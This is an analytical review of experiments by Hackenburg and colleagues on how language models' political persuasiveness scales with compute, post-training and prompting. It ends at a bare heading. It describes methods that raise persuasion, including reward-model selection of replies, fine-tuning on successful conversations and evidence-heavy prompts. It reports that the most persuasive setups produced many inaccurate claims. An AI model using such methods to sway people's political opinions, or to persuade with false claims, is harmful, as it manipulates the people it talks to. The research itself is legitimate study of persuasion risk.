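These comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem. About 350 people read Qwen1.5-7B's messages. If their answers vary as much as in the earlier examples, the difference between it and a leading model has a margin of error of roughly 3 points, allowing for luck in which 30 messages it wrote. A real gap of a point or two could easily go undetected. Qwen1.5-7B was also among the best of the 14 small models in the experiment, and with that many, one or two will look better than they are by chance. The slope is more reliable because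 it uses all 24 models, and it is clearly positive.

### Task completion

A slope by itself gives no reason for gains to stop. For that, one needs to know why larger models were more persuasive, and Hackenburg and colleagues looked for the answer in the messages. They measured each message's length, variety of vocabulary, reading difficulty, and share of moral and emotional language. They also gave each message a task completion score from 0 to 3, with one point for each of these conditions:

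- the spelling, punctuation and grammar are mostly correct;
- the message is mostly about the assigned issue;
- it mostly argues for the assigned side.

Two of the researchers independently scored 200 messages and agreed on 581 of 600 judgements, and a third settled the rest. GPT-4 matched the resulting scores 96% of the time, so the researchers had it score the full set. Its agreement was lowest, at 91.5%, on whether a message argued for the right side.

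The standard is low, since a dull, predictable argument gets full marks if it is readable and on the right side. Even so, many of the small models fell short of it. This score was the only feature that significantly predicted how persuasive a model was. Models that averaged 2 or less did not persuade people at all, and between 2.5 and 3, persuasiveness rose steeply with the score.

A hypothetical example shows how this could account for the whole effect of model size. Suppose any competent message moves opinion by 8 points, and an incoherent or irrelevant one has no effect. A small model that writes a competent message a quarter of the time has an average effect of 2 points. A larger model that succeeds three-quarters of the time has an average effect of 6 points, and one that always succeeds has an effect of 8. Making the model even larger adds nothing. Persuasiveness has risen fourfold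 from the smallest model to the largest, although the largest model's competent messages are no more persuasive than the smallest's.

The data fit this account in two respects. First, larger models were better at the task, and GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus got the maximum score. Second, when the researchers added this score to the main regression, it significantly predicted persuasiveness, while the slope on model size shrank towards zero and was no longer statistically significant.

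### How far the explanation holds

This account is almost certainly right in part, because a message that is off topic or that readers can't follow will not persuade them to support a policy. It is uncertain whether competence at the task explains all of the advantage of larger models or only the gains among the smallest models.

Models with higher task completion scores are better in other ways too. They probably know more about Medicaid and choose better arguments. If these abilities improve over the same range of model sizes, the regression will attribute their effect to the score. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge this and say the inference "should be held lightly". The score is also so closely correlated with size that a regression on 24 models can barely separate their effects, which by itself makes size less likely to reach significance. A more direct test would show people only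 messages that got full marks for task completion and check whether those from larger models are still more persuasive.

The analysis was also exploratory, because the preregistered plan covered the slope but not the search for its cause. The link between task completion and persuasiveness is unlikely to be a chance result, since a message obviously has to be coherent to persuade. But without a plan for this analysis, the researchers could choose how to define the score and how to enter it in the regression, and the claim that size stops mattering depends more on those choices than the link does.

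The conversation study gives some reason to doubt that competence alone explains persuasiveness. Its Llama3-8B could presumably write readable English on the right topic, yet Llama3-405B, with the same post-training, moved opinion by 3.5 points more. Qwen1.5-7B nearly matched the leading models in single messages but moved opinion about 3 points less than GPT-4o in conversation. The single-message and conversation experiments used different countries, issues and tuning data, so this comparison isn't controlled. Still, it suggests that larger models have advantages that don't show in a competent 200-word message.

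Hackenburg and colleagues thought this view plausible when they published the message study. A 200-word message has room for only a few arguments, so a model that can produce thirty relevant facts can't fit in many more than a model that can produce eight.

Later evidence confirms that a restrictive format can make a strong model less persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with elite competitive debaters. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its effect fell by 4.2 points (95% interval 2.8 to 5.5), and it was no longer more persuasive than debaters who had trained against it.

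That experiment changed length and speed together, so we can't tell how much each one matters. It also included no small models. A short format flattens the relation between size and persuasion only if it reduces large models' persuasiveness more than small models', which is untested. Such a difference would make sense if large models can make more points.

### The predicted ceiling

The 2024 preprint already predicted an "imminent ceiling" for static messages, which people read without being able to reply. At the time, the prediction rested mainly on task completion. The "log scaling law" in the preprint's title does not imply a ceiling, since a straight line on a logarithmic axis never stops rising. The ceiling follows from the further claim that persuasiveness increased because task completion improved, and that task completion can improve no further.

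For the published version, Hackenburg and colleagues also fitted several curves to the data. A log-logistic curve, which rises and then flattens towards a limit, fitted best, though only modestly better than some of the others. Extending it to models far larger than any in the study, they estimated that a model of 3 trillion parameters would be less than 1 point more persuasive than one of 300 billion, and that a model of 30 trillion would be 1.25 points more persuasive. The curve's limit is about 12 points, averaged over the issues.

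The forecast depends heavily on the choice of curve. The researchers also tried a power law, and with it the same extrapolation gives gains of perhaps 5 points. They had not preregistered this comparison, and they note that the difference between 1 point and 5 could decide an election.

The published paper is worded more cautiously than the preprint, though the experiment and main estimates are the same. The preprint says that task completion "appears to account for" the advantage of larger models, and that further scaling "will not much increase" the persuasiveness of static messages. The published version says that coherence "may mediate" the advantage, and that scaling "may not significantly increase" persuasiveness. A summary from Bocconi University, where co-author Paul Röttger works, drops most of this caution and attributes the leading models' edge simply to writing legible, relevant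 messages more often. It also suggests that governments may need to worry less about model size than about how people deploy the models. That suggestion is reasonable even if persuasiveness turns out not to level off, since the study found that small, cheap models could already match human authors.

Hackenburg and colleagues limit the prediction to single political messages, such as an email, a leaflet or a social media post, written by models that have no information about the reader and no special training in persuasion. They expect that such training could raise the maximum persuasiveness.

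The researchers also consider whether OpenAI and Anthropic might have tuned their models to be less persuasive. These were the two largest models in the sample, so such tuning would make persuasiveness appear to level off when it had not. The researchers think this unlikely, because the tuning would probably also harm creative writing and argument, and because both models wrote every message they were asked for. The second reason is only partly convincing, because a model that hasn't been trained to refuse can still argue more mildly than it is able to.

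Their sample overrepresented liberals, Democrats and women. If these groups are easier to persuade, all the estimated effects will be somewhat too high, but the researchers see no strong reason why this would change the shape of the curve.

Models have grown since, and there is still little evidence on single messages. In the conversation study, the effect of GPT-4.5's 200-word messages was within a point of GPT-4o's, although GPT-4.5 took more than five times as much compute to train, according to the estimates Hackenburg and colleagues use. This matches the prediction. But the two models wrote for different studies, with different issues and participants, and OpenAI post-trained them differently.

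*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) also finds no significant difference in persuasiveness between the GPT-3, GPT-4 and Claude 3 generations. But it compares only five, four and three cases respectively, so it could easily have missed a difference of the size at issue here.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) object in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that the message study can't show how persuasive the latest models are, because it exposed people to just one message and included no model newer than 2024. Their own experiments use models from 2025, but only in conversation, so they don't test whether gains level off for static messages.

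## The view that post-training and prompting matter more than compute

Even if compute makes models more persuasive, other choices by developers or campaigners may matter more. In the conversation study, Hackenburg and colleagues also trained some models specifically to persuade, varied the models' instructions, and gave some models personal information about the participant. They conclude that near-future gains in persuasiveness will probably come more from post-training and prompting than from larger models. In their experiments, post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51% and prompting by as much as 27%.

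### Training a model to persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues used conversations from the first of their three studies to train models for the second. They tried two methods, fine-tuning and a reward model.

The researchers fine-tuned models to imitate successful conversations. To select these, they first discarded conversations with the six least persuasive models. For each remaining conversation, they used a regression to predict the participant's final opinion from the earlier opinion, the issue, and personal details such as age and party. They kept the quarter of conversations in which the final opinion most exceeded the prediction, and trained chat-tuned versions of Llama3.1-8B and Llama3.1-405B on 9,270 of these.

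A reward model predicts which reply will persuade most. To build one, Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations, including unsuccessful ones. They trained it to predict, from the conversation up to each turn, how persuasive the whole conversation would be. They also trained it to predict the participant's next message and later ratings of the conversation, because these extra tasks make a model less likely to memorize its training examples.

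During a live conversation, the persuading model wrote 12 candidate replies at each turn (20 in the third study). The reward model scored them all, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score. This method leaves the persuading model's parameters unchanged. It works by selection, so the gain depends on how much the candidates differ and how well the scores track their real persuasiveness. If the candidates' persuasiveness follows a bell curve, the expected gain from choosing one of 12 replies is roughly

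gain = 1.6 × r × s

where s is the standard deviation of persuasiveness among the candidates and r is the correlation between predicted and actual persuasiveness. With 20 candidates, the 1.6 becomes 1.9. If a model writes nearly the same reply every time, s is close to zero and even a perfect reward model can't help much.

The second study tested both methods, separately and together, on the two Llama models. The table gives the persuasive effects in points.

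| Training beyond ordinary chat-tuning | Llama3.1-8B | Llama3.1-405B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.93 | 7.64 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations | 6.72 | 7.81 |
| Reward model | 8.97 | 9.76 |
| Both | 9.07 | 9.93 |

Across the two models, the reward model added 2.32 points (95% interval 1.89 to 2.75). Fine-tuning added 0.26 points, which is not reliably different from zero. One likely explanation for fine-tuning's small effect is that people's answers change for many reasons besides the quality of the conversation, so the selected quarter probably contained many ordinary conversations with lucky outcomes. The reward model learned from equally noisy outcomes, but it had six times as many conversations and could compare successes with failures.

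The 51% figure comes from Llama3.1-8B, whose effect rose from about 6 points to 9. Hackenburg and colleagues point out in the preprint that the increase made the model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 release of GPT-4o, which took an estimated 50 times as much compute to train. They infer that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems.

That inference needs a qualification, because a large model chose the small model's replies. The reward model, a version of GPT-4o, scored a dozen candidate replies at every turn, and training it took tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants. Someone could rent much of this through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, as the researchers did, but the experiment doesn't show that a system small enough for a laptop would be as persuasive. Such a system would need a small reward model, which the researchers did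 not test.

The reward model helped developer post-trained models much less. It added an average of 0.63 points (0.21 to 1.05) to their persuasive effect, which averaged 9.8 points without it. It added nothing in the second study and 0.80 points in the third. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial post-training makes a model's replies more consistent, so the reward model has less variety to choose from. Commercial post-training may also already provide some of what the reward model adds.

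### The same model with different post-training

The best-known evidence for this view is a comparison between the August 2024 and March 2025 releases of GPT-4o, which have the same estimated training compute. In the third study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the newer release was more persuasive by 3.50 points. For comparison, the slope for all models predicts a gain of 1.59 points from a tenfold increase in compute and 3.19 points from a hundredfold increase.

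The effects reported for the two releases, 11.76 and 8.62 points, differ by 3.14 points, not 3.50. According to the supplement, the 3.50 figure also includes conversations in which the reward model chose the replies. The effects in those conversations were 12.74 and 8.89 points, a gap of 3.85, and the average of the two gaps is 3.50. A direct comparison without the reward model gives 3.15 points (2.32 to 3.99), which is the better estimate of the difference between the releases as OpenAI supplied them.

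This correction affects a prominent claim in AISI's summary, that the difference between the releases exceeded the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in compute. That is true if the difference is 3.50 points, but not quite if it is 3.15. The prediction has a credible interval of about 2.1 to 4.3 points, so neither figure is clearly above or below it. With the slope for chat-tuned models, the predicted gain is 3.7 points, more than either figure. The difference between the releases was therefore roughly as large as the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in compute, and clearly larger than the gain from a tenfold one.

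Attributing the whole gap to post-training assumes that OpenAI did no further pretraining between August and March, which outsiders can't check.

Alibaba's Qwen1.5-72B provides a comparison without this problem. In the first study, Hackenburg and colleagues tested Alibaba's chat version and one they had chat-tuned themselves from the same pretrained model. Alibaba's version moved opinion by 8.7 points and the researchers' version by 6.3. The 2.4-point difference has a margin of error of roughly 1.5 points, so its size is uncertain, but pretraining compute can't explain it. As far as anyone has reported, Alibaba didn't design its post-training for political persuasion.

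More compute also didn't guarantee a more persuasive product. GPT-4.5 took an estimated 5.5 times as much compute to train as GPT-4o, and Grok-3 about 12 times as much. In the third study, GPT-4.5 moved opinion by 10.5 points and Grok-3 by 9.1, both reliably less than the March release of GPT-4o.

### Instructions and personal information

Changing a model's instructions requires no training. The table compares seven of the study's prompts with the eighth, a basic one that only asked the model to be as persuasive as possible. The differences are averages across the studies.

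| Strategy in the prompt | Difference from the basic prompt (points) |
|---|---|
| Information: present facts and evidence | +2.29 |
| Mix: choose freely among the strategies | +1.37 |
| Debate: combine many kinds of argument and rebut objections | +1.26 |
| Norms: show that other people agree | +0.04 |
| Storytelling | −0.02 |
| Moral reframing: appeal to the person's own values | −0.78 |
| Deep canvassing: ask and listen before arguing | −1.53 |

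The information prompt told the model to lead with its strongest evidence, concentrate on facts the person probably didn't know, cite studies, and build a logical case rather than an emotional one. The average effect with this prompt was 10.60 points, 27% more than the 8.34 points with the basic prompt. The study's slopes imply that getting the same 2.29-point gain by increasing compute would take 18 to 28 times as much compute.

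The models seem to have followed these instructions. GPT-4o graded 1,000 of the conversations for signs of each strategy, and the assigned strategy scored highest under every prompt, although no human checked the grades. The ranking may still be specific to AI, since a story about someone's hardship or an invitation to share one's feelings may work less well when it comes from a chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that their results do not show these strategies to be weak in general.

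Personalization increased persuasiveness less than many people have feared. The researchers tried adding the participant's initial opinion and reasons to the prompt, fine-tuning on conversations that included personal details, and giving those details to the reward model. The details covered nine characteristics, including age, party and trust in AI. On average, personalization added 0.43 points (0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points, and no method added more than one point.

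This comparison measures only the value of knowing about someone in advance, not the full value of tailoring an argument, because even a model without a profile could adapt to what the participant wrote during the conversation. A profile might help more in a one-way message, where the model can't learn anything from the reader.

### Information density

Hackenburg and colleagues propose that the most effective methods worked largely by increasing information density, the number of fact-checkable claims a model makes in a conversation. They used GPT-4o to extract the claims from every message, and it found 466,769. To check its counts, two professional fact-checkers independently counted the claims in 198 messages. GPT-4o's counts correlated more strongly with the fact-checkers' average (0.87) than the two fact-checkers' counts did with each other (0.78).

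All 198 messages came from the August 2024 release of GPT-4o, so the check provides little evidence of how well the method counts claims in a small model's clumsier text. But the researchers repeated their analyses with participants' ratings of how much they had learned, and found the same pattern.

The prompts provide the best test of the idea because the researchers assigned them at random. Prompts that produced more claims generally produced larger effects, which grew by an average of 0.30 points per additional claim (0.23 to 0.38). The correlation across prompts was 0.77, but its credible interval is wide (0.09 to 0.99) because there were only eight prompts.

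The number of claims does not fully explain persuasiveness. In the third study, the norms prompt produced about 12 claims per conversation and the basic prompt only 4, yet the basic prompt was slightly more persuasive. The information prompt produced 17 more claims than the basic one, which at 0.30 points each would add 5 points, but the actual difference was 2.8. The content of the claims and how the model uses them must also matter.

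Hackenburg and colleagues estimated how much information density explains overall in two stages. First, they trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict the average number of claims in each experimental condition from the study, model, post-training, prompt and personalization. Then they used the predicted number of claims, each participant's earlier opinion and the study to predict final opinions.

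They compared the accuracy of these predictions with a lower benchmark, which leaves out the number of claims, and an upper one, which adds another random forest's direct predictions of how persuasive each condition would be. The upper benchmark approximates the most variation that knowing the condition could explain. For example, if the lower benchmark explains 70% of the variation in final opinions, the upper one explains 71%, and adding the number of claims raises the lower figure to 70.44%, then information density accounts for 44% of the explainable difference.

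The number of factual claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion between all conditions, and 75% among developer post-trained models. Variation between conditions is only a small part of the variation between people. These figures also don't prove that the claims caused the persuasion. An instruction to present evidence changes a reply's length, structure and tone as well as its number of facts, and the researchers did not vary the number of facts alone.

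### The loss of accuracy

A version of GPT-4o that could search the web rated 81% of the claims across all conversations as accurate. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with the fact-checkers' average ratings. But the methods that most increased persuasion generally made models less accurate. The reward model lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points in the Llama models, and the share was 12.5 points lower in the March release of GPT-4o than in the August release. The information prompt reduced accuracy further, as this table from the third study shows. The table includes conversations with and without the reward model.

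| Model | Prompt | Effect (points) | Claims per conversation | Accurate claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | Information | 10.4 | 10.9 | 84% |
| | Other | 8.5 | 2.9 | 90% |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | Information | 15.4 | 27.8 | 62% |
| | Other | 11.8 | 9.4 | 78% |
| GPT-4.5 | Information | 15.5 | 22.3 | 72% |
| | Other | 10.5 | 8.3 | 82% |
| Grok-3 | Information | 11.8 | 35.3 | 45% |
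| | Other | 9.0 | 13.0 | 73% |

Inaccurate claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told Llama3.1-405B to make up information, it became slightly less accurate but not more persuasive. In the third study, conditions with more claims were more persuasive, but additional inaccurate claims were associated with almost no gain in persuasion. This may help explain why Grok-3 made the most claims without being the most persuasive. AISI suggests that a model supplying more and more facts eventually runs out of reliable ones.

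### Comparing compute with the alternatives

The GPT-4o result shows that post-training can have a large effect, but one pair of releases can't show how large the effect usually is. Unlike a tenfold increase in compute, a new release isn't a defined amount of change. OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o between August and March could have been a minor update or the work of hundreds of people, and the next release could add 3 points, add nothing or make the model less persuasive. If the reward model's effect of 0.63 points on commercial models is typical instead, a tenfold increase in compute looks like the stronger option.

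A fairer comparison would measure compute and post-training in money or time. If, for illustration, a developer's training compute grew tenfold every two years, it would roughly double in the nearly eight months between the two releases. That would add about half a point, compared with the 3.15 points that separate the releases. This makes a strong case for post-training, but the case rests on a single pair of releases, which stands out partly because the gap between them was so large.

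Compute and post-training may also work together. A larger model might respond better to persuasion training because it has more knowledge and skill to draw on, in which case their effects can't simply be ranked. The table of Llama results gives no support to this idea. The reward model added 3.0 points to the small model and 2.1 to the large one, so it reduced the large model's lead from 1.7 points to 0.8. (The lead of 2.2 points in the analysis of compute is larger because, judging by the participant counts, that analysis also included about 2,800 extra conversations in which the large model had instructions to use information.)

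Hackenburg and colleagues don't report testing whether the gain from the reward model differed between the two model sizes. A rough calculation from their standard errors puts the margin of error on the 0.9-point difference at more than a point, so the gains could be equal. With only two sizes, the result also can't show how the gain changes between them. The large model was more persuasive under every kind of training, as one would expect if compute and post-training both contribute.

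Prompting gives some evidence in the other direction. In the third study, the information prompt increased GPT-4.5's effect by 5.0 points but the August GPT-4o's by only 1.8, a difference of 3.15 points (1.35 to 4.94). In the first study's conversations on ten issues, where many of the models were small, the same prompt added just 1.4 points on average, and the debate prompt added more. The information prompt tells models to present evidence, so it probably helps more when a model can produce a lot of it.

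A model's compute does not reliably predict how much it gains from the prompt, though. Grok-3 had the most compute, but its gain was not significantly larger than that of the August GPT-4o. The March GPT-4o gained 3.5 points, with the same estimated compute as the August release. The paper's methods section describes the difference between the two GPT-4o gains as significant, but the supplement gives a p-value of 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

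Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining every method. They trained a random forest to predict the most persuasive combinations of model, post-training, prompt and personalization, and measured the effect in the 500 conversations with the highest predictions. The effect was 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4, and 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. These conversations contained 22.5 claims on average, of which 30% were inaccurate. Getting the additional 6.5 points from compute alone would take more than a 10,000-fold increase, according to the slope for all models. But the researchers also optimized the choice of model, so part of that gain may come from compute.

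## Whether the curve flattens or keeps rising

People who compare the effects of compute and post-training usually assume that each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. If gains shrink as models grow, a slope based on that assumption overstates what the next tenfold increase will add. The two projects' findings on this seem to conflict. Hackenburg and colleagues found "sharply diminishing returns" in the message study but "a reliable persuasive return to model scale" in the conversation study.

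The main result of both studies is that persuasiveness rises in a straight line against the logarithm of scale, so it keeps rising as models grow, but each added parameter contributes less. In the message study, gaining a point takes about 2.2 times as many parameters, so a model with 7 billion parameters needs 8.5 billion more, and one with 300 billion needs about 360 billion more.

### Converting one slope into the other

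The message study's slope of 1.26 points per natural-log unit is 1.26 × 2.303 = 2.90 points per tenfold increase in parameters. Converting that to compute requires an assumption about how much training text the larger models get:

| Training text when parameters grow tenfold | Growth in compute | Points per tenfold increase in compute | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 10 times | 2.90 | 1.50 to 4.31 |
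| Also grows tenfold | 100 times | 1.45 | 0.75 to 2.15 |

The conversation study's slope for chat-tuned models is 1.83, between the two. The slopes would match exactly if training text grew a little under fourfold for every tenfold increase in parameters.

The parameter counts of the chat-tuned models are public, so one can avoid the assumption by using parameters in place of compute. A simple unweighted fit to the ten chat-tuned models in the first conversation experiment then gives about 2.8 points per tenfold increase in parameters. Adding the two Llama models from the second experiment lowers this to about 2.5. Both figures are close to the message study's 2.90, so they provide no evidence for Hackenburg and colleagues' suggestion that persuasion could rise faster with scale in conversation than in single messages.

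The match is partly luck, because the experiments differ in many ways. One tested 200-word messages on US adults, and the other tested conversations of about seven turns on UK adults, with a different list of issues. The message study also included much smaller models, down to 70 million parameters. Some of them could barely write a usable argument, which lowers the left end of the line and makes it steeper. If the message study's two closed models are larger than the researchers assumed, the true slope is probably lower than 1.26.

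### What a bend would look like

The next table compares three hypothetical curves, which all give an effect of 2 points at 10²² FLOP and 8 points at 10²⁵.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Straight line | S-curve with a ceiling of 10 | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10²³ | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| 10²⁴ | 6.0 | 6.1 | 5.0 |
| 10²⁵ | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 10²⁶ | 10.0 | 9.1 | 12.7 |
| 10²⁷ | 12.0 | 9.6 | 20.2 |

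The straight line adds 2 points at every step. The power law adds a constant percentage, so its gains in points keep growing. The S-curve starts slowly, rises fastest in the middle and then flattens towards its ceiling. Between 10²² and 10²⁵ FLOP, it stays within 0.2 of a point of the straight line, so an experiment that covers only this middle section will find a straight line. Two steps later, the S-curve is more than 2 points below the line.

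### Tests in the message study

Hackenburg and colleagues first tested whether the curve bends by adding the square and then the cube of the logarithm of model size to their regression. A negative coefficient on the square would mean that gains shrink as models grow, and a cubic term allows an S-shaped curve. Neither term significantly improved the fit over a straight line.

The researchers based their forecast for much larger models on an exploratory comparison of five formulas. They scored each formula on AIC and BIC, two standard measures that fall as the fit improves and rise with each adjustable number in the formula. They also left out one language model at a time and measured how well each formula predicted the attitudes of that model's readers. Lower is better in every column.

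| Curve | AIC, difference from best | BIC, difference from best | Error on the left-out model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-logistic | 0 | 0 | 1.40 |
| Logistic | 2.9 | 2.9 | 1.39 |
| Straight line on a logarithmic axis | 9.4 | 1.5 | 1.47 |
| Power law | 11.3 | 3.5 | 1.51 |
| Saturating growth | 95.4 | 87.6 | 3.17 |

The log-logistic curve, an S-curve like the one in the hypothetical example, scores better than the straight line on all three measures. Its advantage is substantial by AIC but nearly disappears by BIC, because the penalty for the curve's one extra adjustable number is about 10 in BIC and only 2 in AIC. A curve with a ceiling doesn't necessarily fit well. The saturating-growth curve also levels off, and it did far worse than the straight line.

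The AIC difference probably exaggerates the evidence for an S-curve. For this comparison, the researchers fitted the formulas to individual people's answers without the terms for messages and models that their main regression included. If a model happens to write unusually good messages, the fit therefore counts hundreds of responses to them as separate evidence about the effect of size. Testing the formulas on models left out of the fit is fairer, and the S-curve's advantage in that test is small (1.40 against 1.47).

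The case for flattening also depends on the two closed models, the only ones above 72 billion parameters. When the researchers assumed 1.7 trillion parameters for each instead of 300 billion, the S-shaped curves pulled further ahead, by 15 to 25 on AIC, because the larger figure moves the two models to the right on the graph without making them more persuasive. The strength of the evidence for flattening therefore depends on unconfirmed parameter counts.

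### The test in the conversation study

In the conversation study, Hackenburg and colleagues tested the straight line against a generalized additive model (GAM), a smooth curve with no fixed formula. The fitting procedure penalizes bends, so the curve stays close to straight unless bending improves the fit enough to outweigh the penalty.

They compared the line and the curve by expected log pointwise predictive density (ELPD), which measures how well a regression predicts results it has not seen. In effect, one hides a single estimate, fits the regression to the rest, and checks how much probability density it gave to the hidden value. The logarithm of that density is the score for that estimate, and the ELPD is the sum of the scores for all the estimates. Suppose the hidden effect is 7.95 points. If the line predicts 7.4 and the curve predicts 7.9, each with a standard deviation of 1 point,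 the curve gives the true value about 16% more probability density, so its score is higher by the logarithm of 1.16, or 0.15. A regression scores lower if its predictions are wrong, overconfident, or needlessly vague.

| Models | Estimates | Better predictor | ELPD lead | Standard error of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat-tuned | 12 | Flexible curve | 2.48 | 1.33 |
| Developer post-trained | 10 | Straight line | 1.21 | 0.46 |
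| All (counting dropouts as unpersuaded) | 22 | Straight line | 0.24 | 2.62 |

The curve was never significantly better, but it came close for the chat-tuned models, which also give the cleanest test of scale. Its lead of 2.48 for those models is nearly twice the standard error, and means that the hidden results were about 12 times as probable overall under the curve.

Among developer post-trained models, a straight line did better than a curve, but the line is almost flat, rising 0.32 points per tenfold increase in training compute. The result therefore shows only that a curve did not help explain the scatter among these models, not that persuasion keeps rising. For all models together, the line and the curve did equally well.

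The published effects suggest that the curve flattens for the chat-tuned models. In the first experiment, the three smallest models fall below the fitted line, most of the middle ones lie on or above it, and the largest is almost exactly on it. A rough fit to the seven models up to 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP gives a slope of about 2.7 points per tenfold increase in compute. A fit to the five models from 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP upwards (two models are in both groups) gives about 1.5. The difference between the slopes has a margin of error of at least 1.5 points, so it could be due to chance. If the difference is real, the overall slope of 1.83 averages a steeper rise among small models and a gentler one among large models, and forecasts for larger models should use a slope closer to 1.5.

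Persuasiveness can keep rising with scale even if the curve becomes less steep. Llama's 405-billion-parameter models were clearly more persuasive than its 8-billion-parameter models in both experiments that included them. Hackenburg and colleagues also allow for some flattening, and cite the message study when they write that scale may have mattered more for earlier generations of models than it does now.

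### Why so few models cannot settle it

The failure of a curved fit to beat a straight line is weak evidence against a bend, because the experiments have very few models near the top of the range. Only two of the chat-tuned models, Llama3-405B and Llama3.1-405B, took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and they took almost the same amount, so the shape of the top end of the curve depends on nearly a single point on the compute axis. In the message study, it depends on two models of unknown size.

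The hypothetical line and S-curve are hard to tell apart with existing models. They differ by less than 0.2 points between 10²² and 10²⁵ FLOP, and by about 0.4 points at the compute of the largest chat-tuned models. For most chat-tuned models, the standard error of the effect is between 0.3 and 0.6 points. Recruiting more participants would not be enough, because models of the same size also differ by about a point. At 10²⁶ FLOP the curves are 0.9 points apart, but researchers would still need at least five models of that size, all with the same post-training, to distinguish them.

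Leaving out one model at a time doesn't solve this. Most models fall between smaller and larger ones, so the test mainly measures how well a curve predicts values between known points. It checks whether the curve continues correctly only when the largest model is left out, and even then, for chat-tuned models, the other 405-billion-parameter Llama remains in the data.

The evidence is compatible with either a straight line or a curve that is already flattening gradually. Chat-tuned models kept improving up to about 10²⁵ FLOP, which is evidence against a sharp levelling-off in conversation below that point. Flattening is more plausible for single messages, because the leading models already had perfect task completion scores, but the statistical preference for an S-curve is modest even there.

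### Points, percentages and the end of the scale

The curve must eventually flatten, because agreement cannot go above 100. If average agreement without persuasion is about 50, no model can raise it by more than 50 points. But the leading models in the conversation study raised it by only 10.6 points, and at a slope of 1.59 points per tenfold increase in compute, reaching the limit would take about 25 more tenfold increases.

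The end of the scale affects individual participants much sooner. Someone who begins at 95 can move up only 5 points, however good the argument. As models become more persuasive, more people reach the top, and the average effect grows more slowly even if the arguments keep improving at the same rate. At least in their ten-issue experiments, both projects reduced this problem by choosing issues on which opinion was moderate. Room to move still mattered in the conversation study, where the average effect was 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed and 9.4 points among all participants.

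Hackenburg and colleagues note that there may also be a psychological limit on how far a single conversation can move people. The largest chat-tuned models were not near any such limit. They moved opinion by less than 9 points, while the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training moved it by 15.9. Scale alone might not be enough to produce the larger effect.

Whether returns diminish also depends on whether gains are measured in points or percentages. An extra 1.59 points is 17% of the average effect of 9.4 points. For the smallest model in the conversation study, whose effect was 1.24 points, the same gain would more than double its persuasiveness. A straight line on a logarithmic axis therefore means steady gains in points but shrinking gains in percentages. Percentage gains would be steady only if persuasion followed a power law.

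Comparing the 51% gain from persuasion training with the 15% that a tenfold increase in compute would add to the leading models overstates the advantage of training, because the starting points differ. The 51% gain came from a small Llama model with a starting effect of about 6 points. On that baseline, the chat-tuned slope of 1.83 points per tenfold increase in compute is a gain of about 31%.

Hackenburg and colleagues also leave open whether larger models increase persuasion by a similar percentage on every issue. Their regression allows a rough check. If gains were strictly proportional, the slope would vary between issues with a standard deviation of about 0.5 and correlate perfectly with the average effect. The estimates are 0.87 for the standard deviation and 0.35 for the correlation, so proportional gains probably explain only part of the variation. With only ten issues, both estimates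 are very uncertain.

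## Whether compute or something else explains the differences

No experiment on persuasion has yet varied training compute over a wide range while keeping everything else about the models the same. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned people to models, but the models' developers had decided how much compute each one got. The experiments therefore give strong evidence that Llama3-405B is more persuasive than Qwen1.5-0.5B, but weaker evidence that compute is the reason.

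A short formula shows how other causes get into the slope. Suppose that a model's persuasive effect depends on its compute and on how well its post-training prepares it to persuade:

effect = a + b × log₁₀(compute) + c × post-training

If researchers can't measure post-training and fit a line to compute alone, the slope they get is, on average,

fitted slope = b + c × d

where d is how much post-training improves with each tenfold increase in compute. If compute adds 1.5 points and the better post-training of larger models adds another point, the fitted slope is 2.5. If larger models have post-training that makes them argue less forcefully, d is negative and the fitted slope is too low. Recruiting more participants doesn't help, because this error has nothing to do with chance.

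### What else changes with compute

The largest models usually get extra post-training, which would tend to make the slope too steep. But companies post-train models to be helpful, popular and safe, and a model trained to give balanced answers may argue less forcefully when told to take a side. A model that refuses to argue for a position barely moves opinion, however capable it is, and how often it refuses depends largely on its developer's policy. GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus wrote every message requested in the message study, so outright refusals didn't distort that comparison.

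The models' pretraining text also differs, and the compute figure reflects the amount of text but not its content. If Meta's text contained more about British politics, its models would have an advantage with UK participants that compute doesn't measure.

Newer models also benefit from better training methods and know about more recent events. This matters most for the developer post-trained models, since OpenAI released GPT-3.5 more than two years before GPT-4.5. It matters less for the chat-tuned ones, which Alibaba and Meta released within about six months of each other in 2024.

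Message length is harder to classify because it may be one of the ways compute increases persuasion. If greater knowledge makes a larger model's messages longer, adjusting for length would remove part of the effect researchers want to measure. If the messages are longer because the developer rewarded long answers, length is a rival explanation and researchers should adjust for it. The same problem arises with information density, which post-training can change by itself. The newer release of GPT-4o made about three times as many factual claims per conversation as the older one, with the same estimated compute.

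The number of messages doesn't explain the slope. In the first conversation experiment, people sent each chat-tuned model between 6.2 and 7.1 messages on average, with no clear trend by size (6.5 for the smallest model and 6.7 for the largest). The larger models may still have written longer replies, because the supplement to the conversation study includes message counts but not word counts. This is much less of a problem in the message study, where every model was asked for about 200 words.

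### Models as their developers release them

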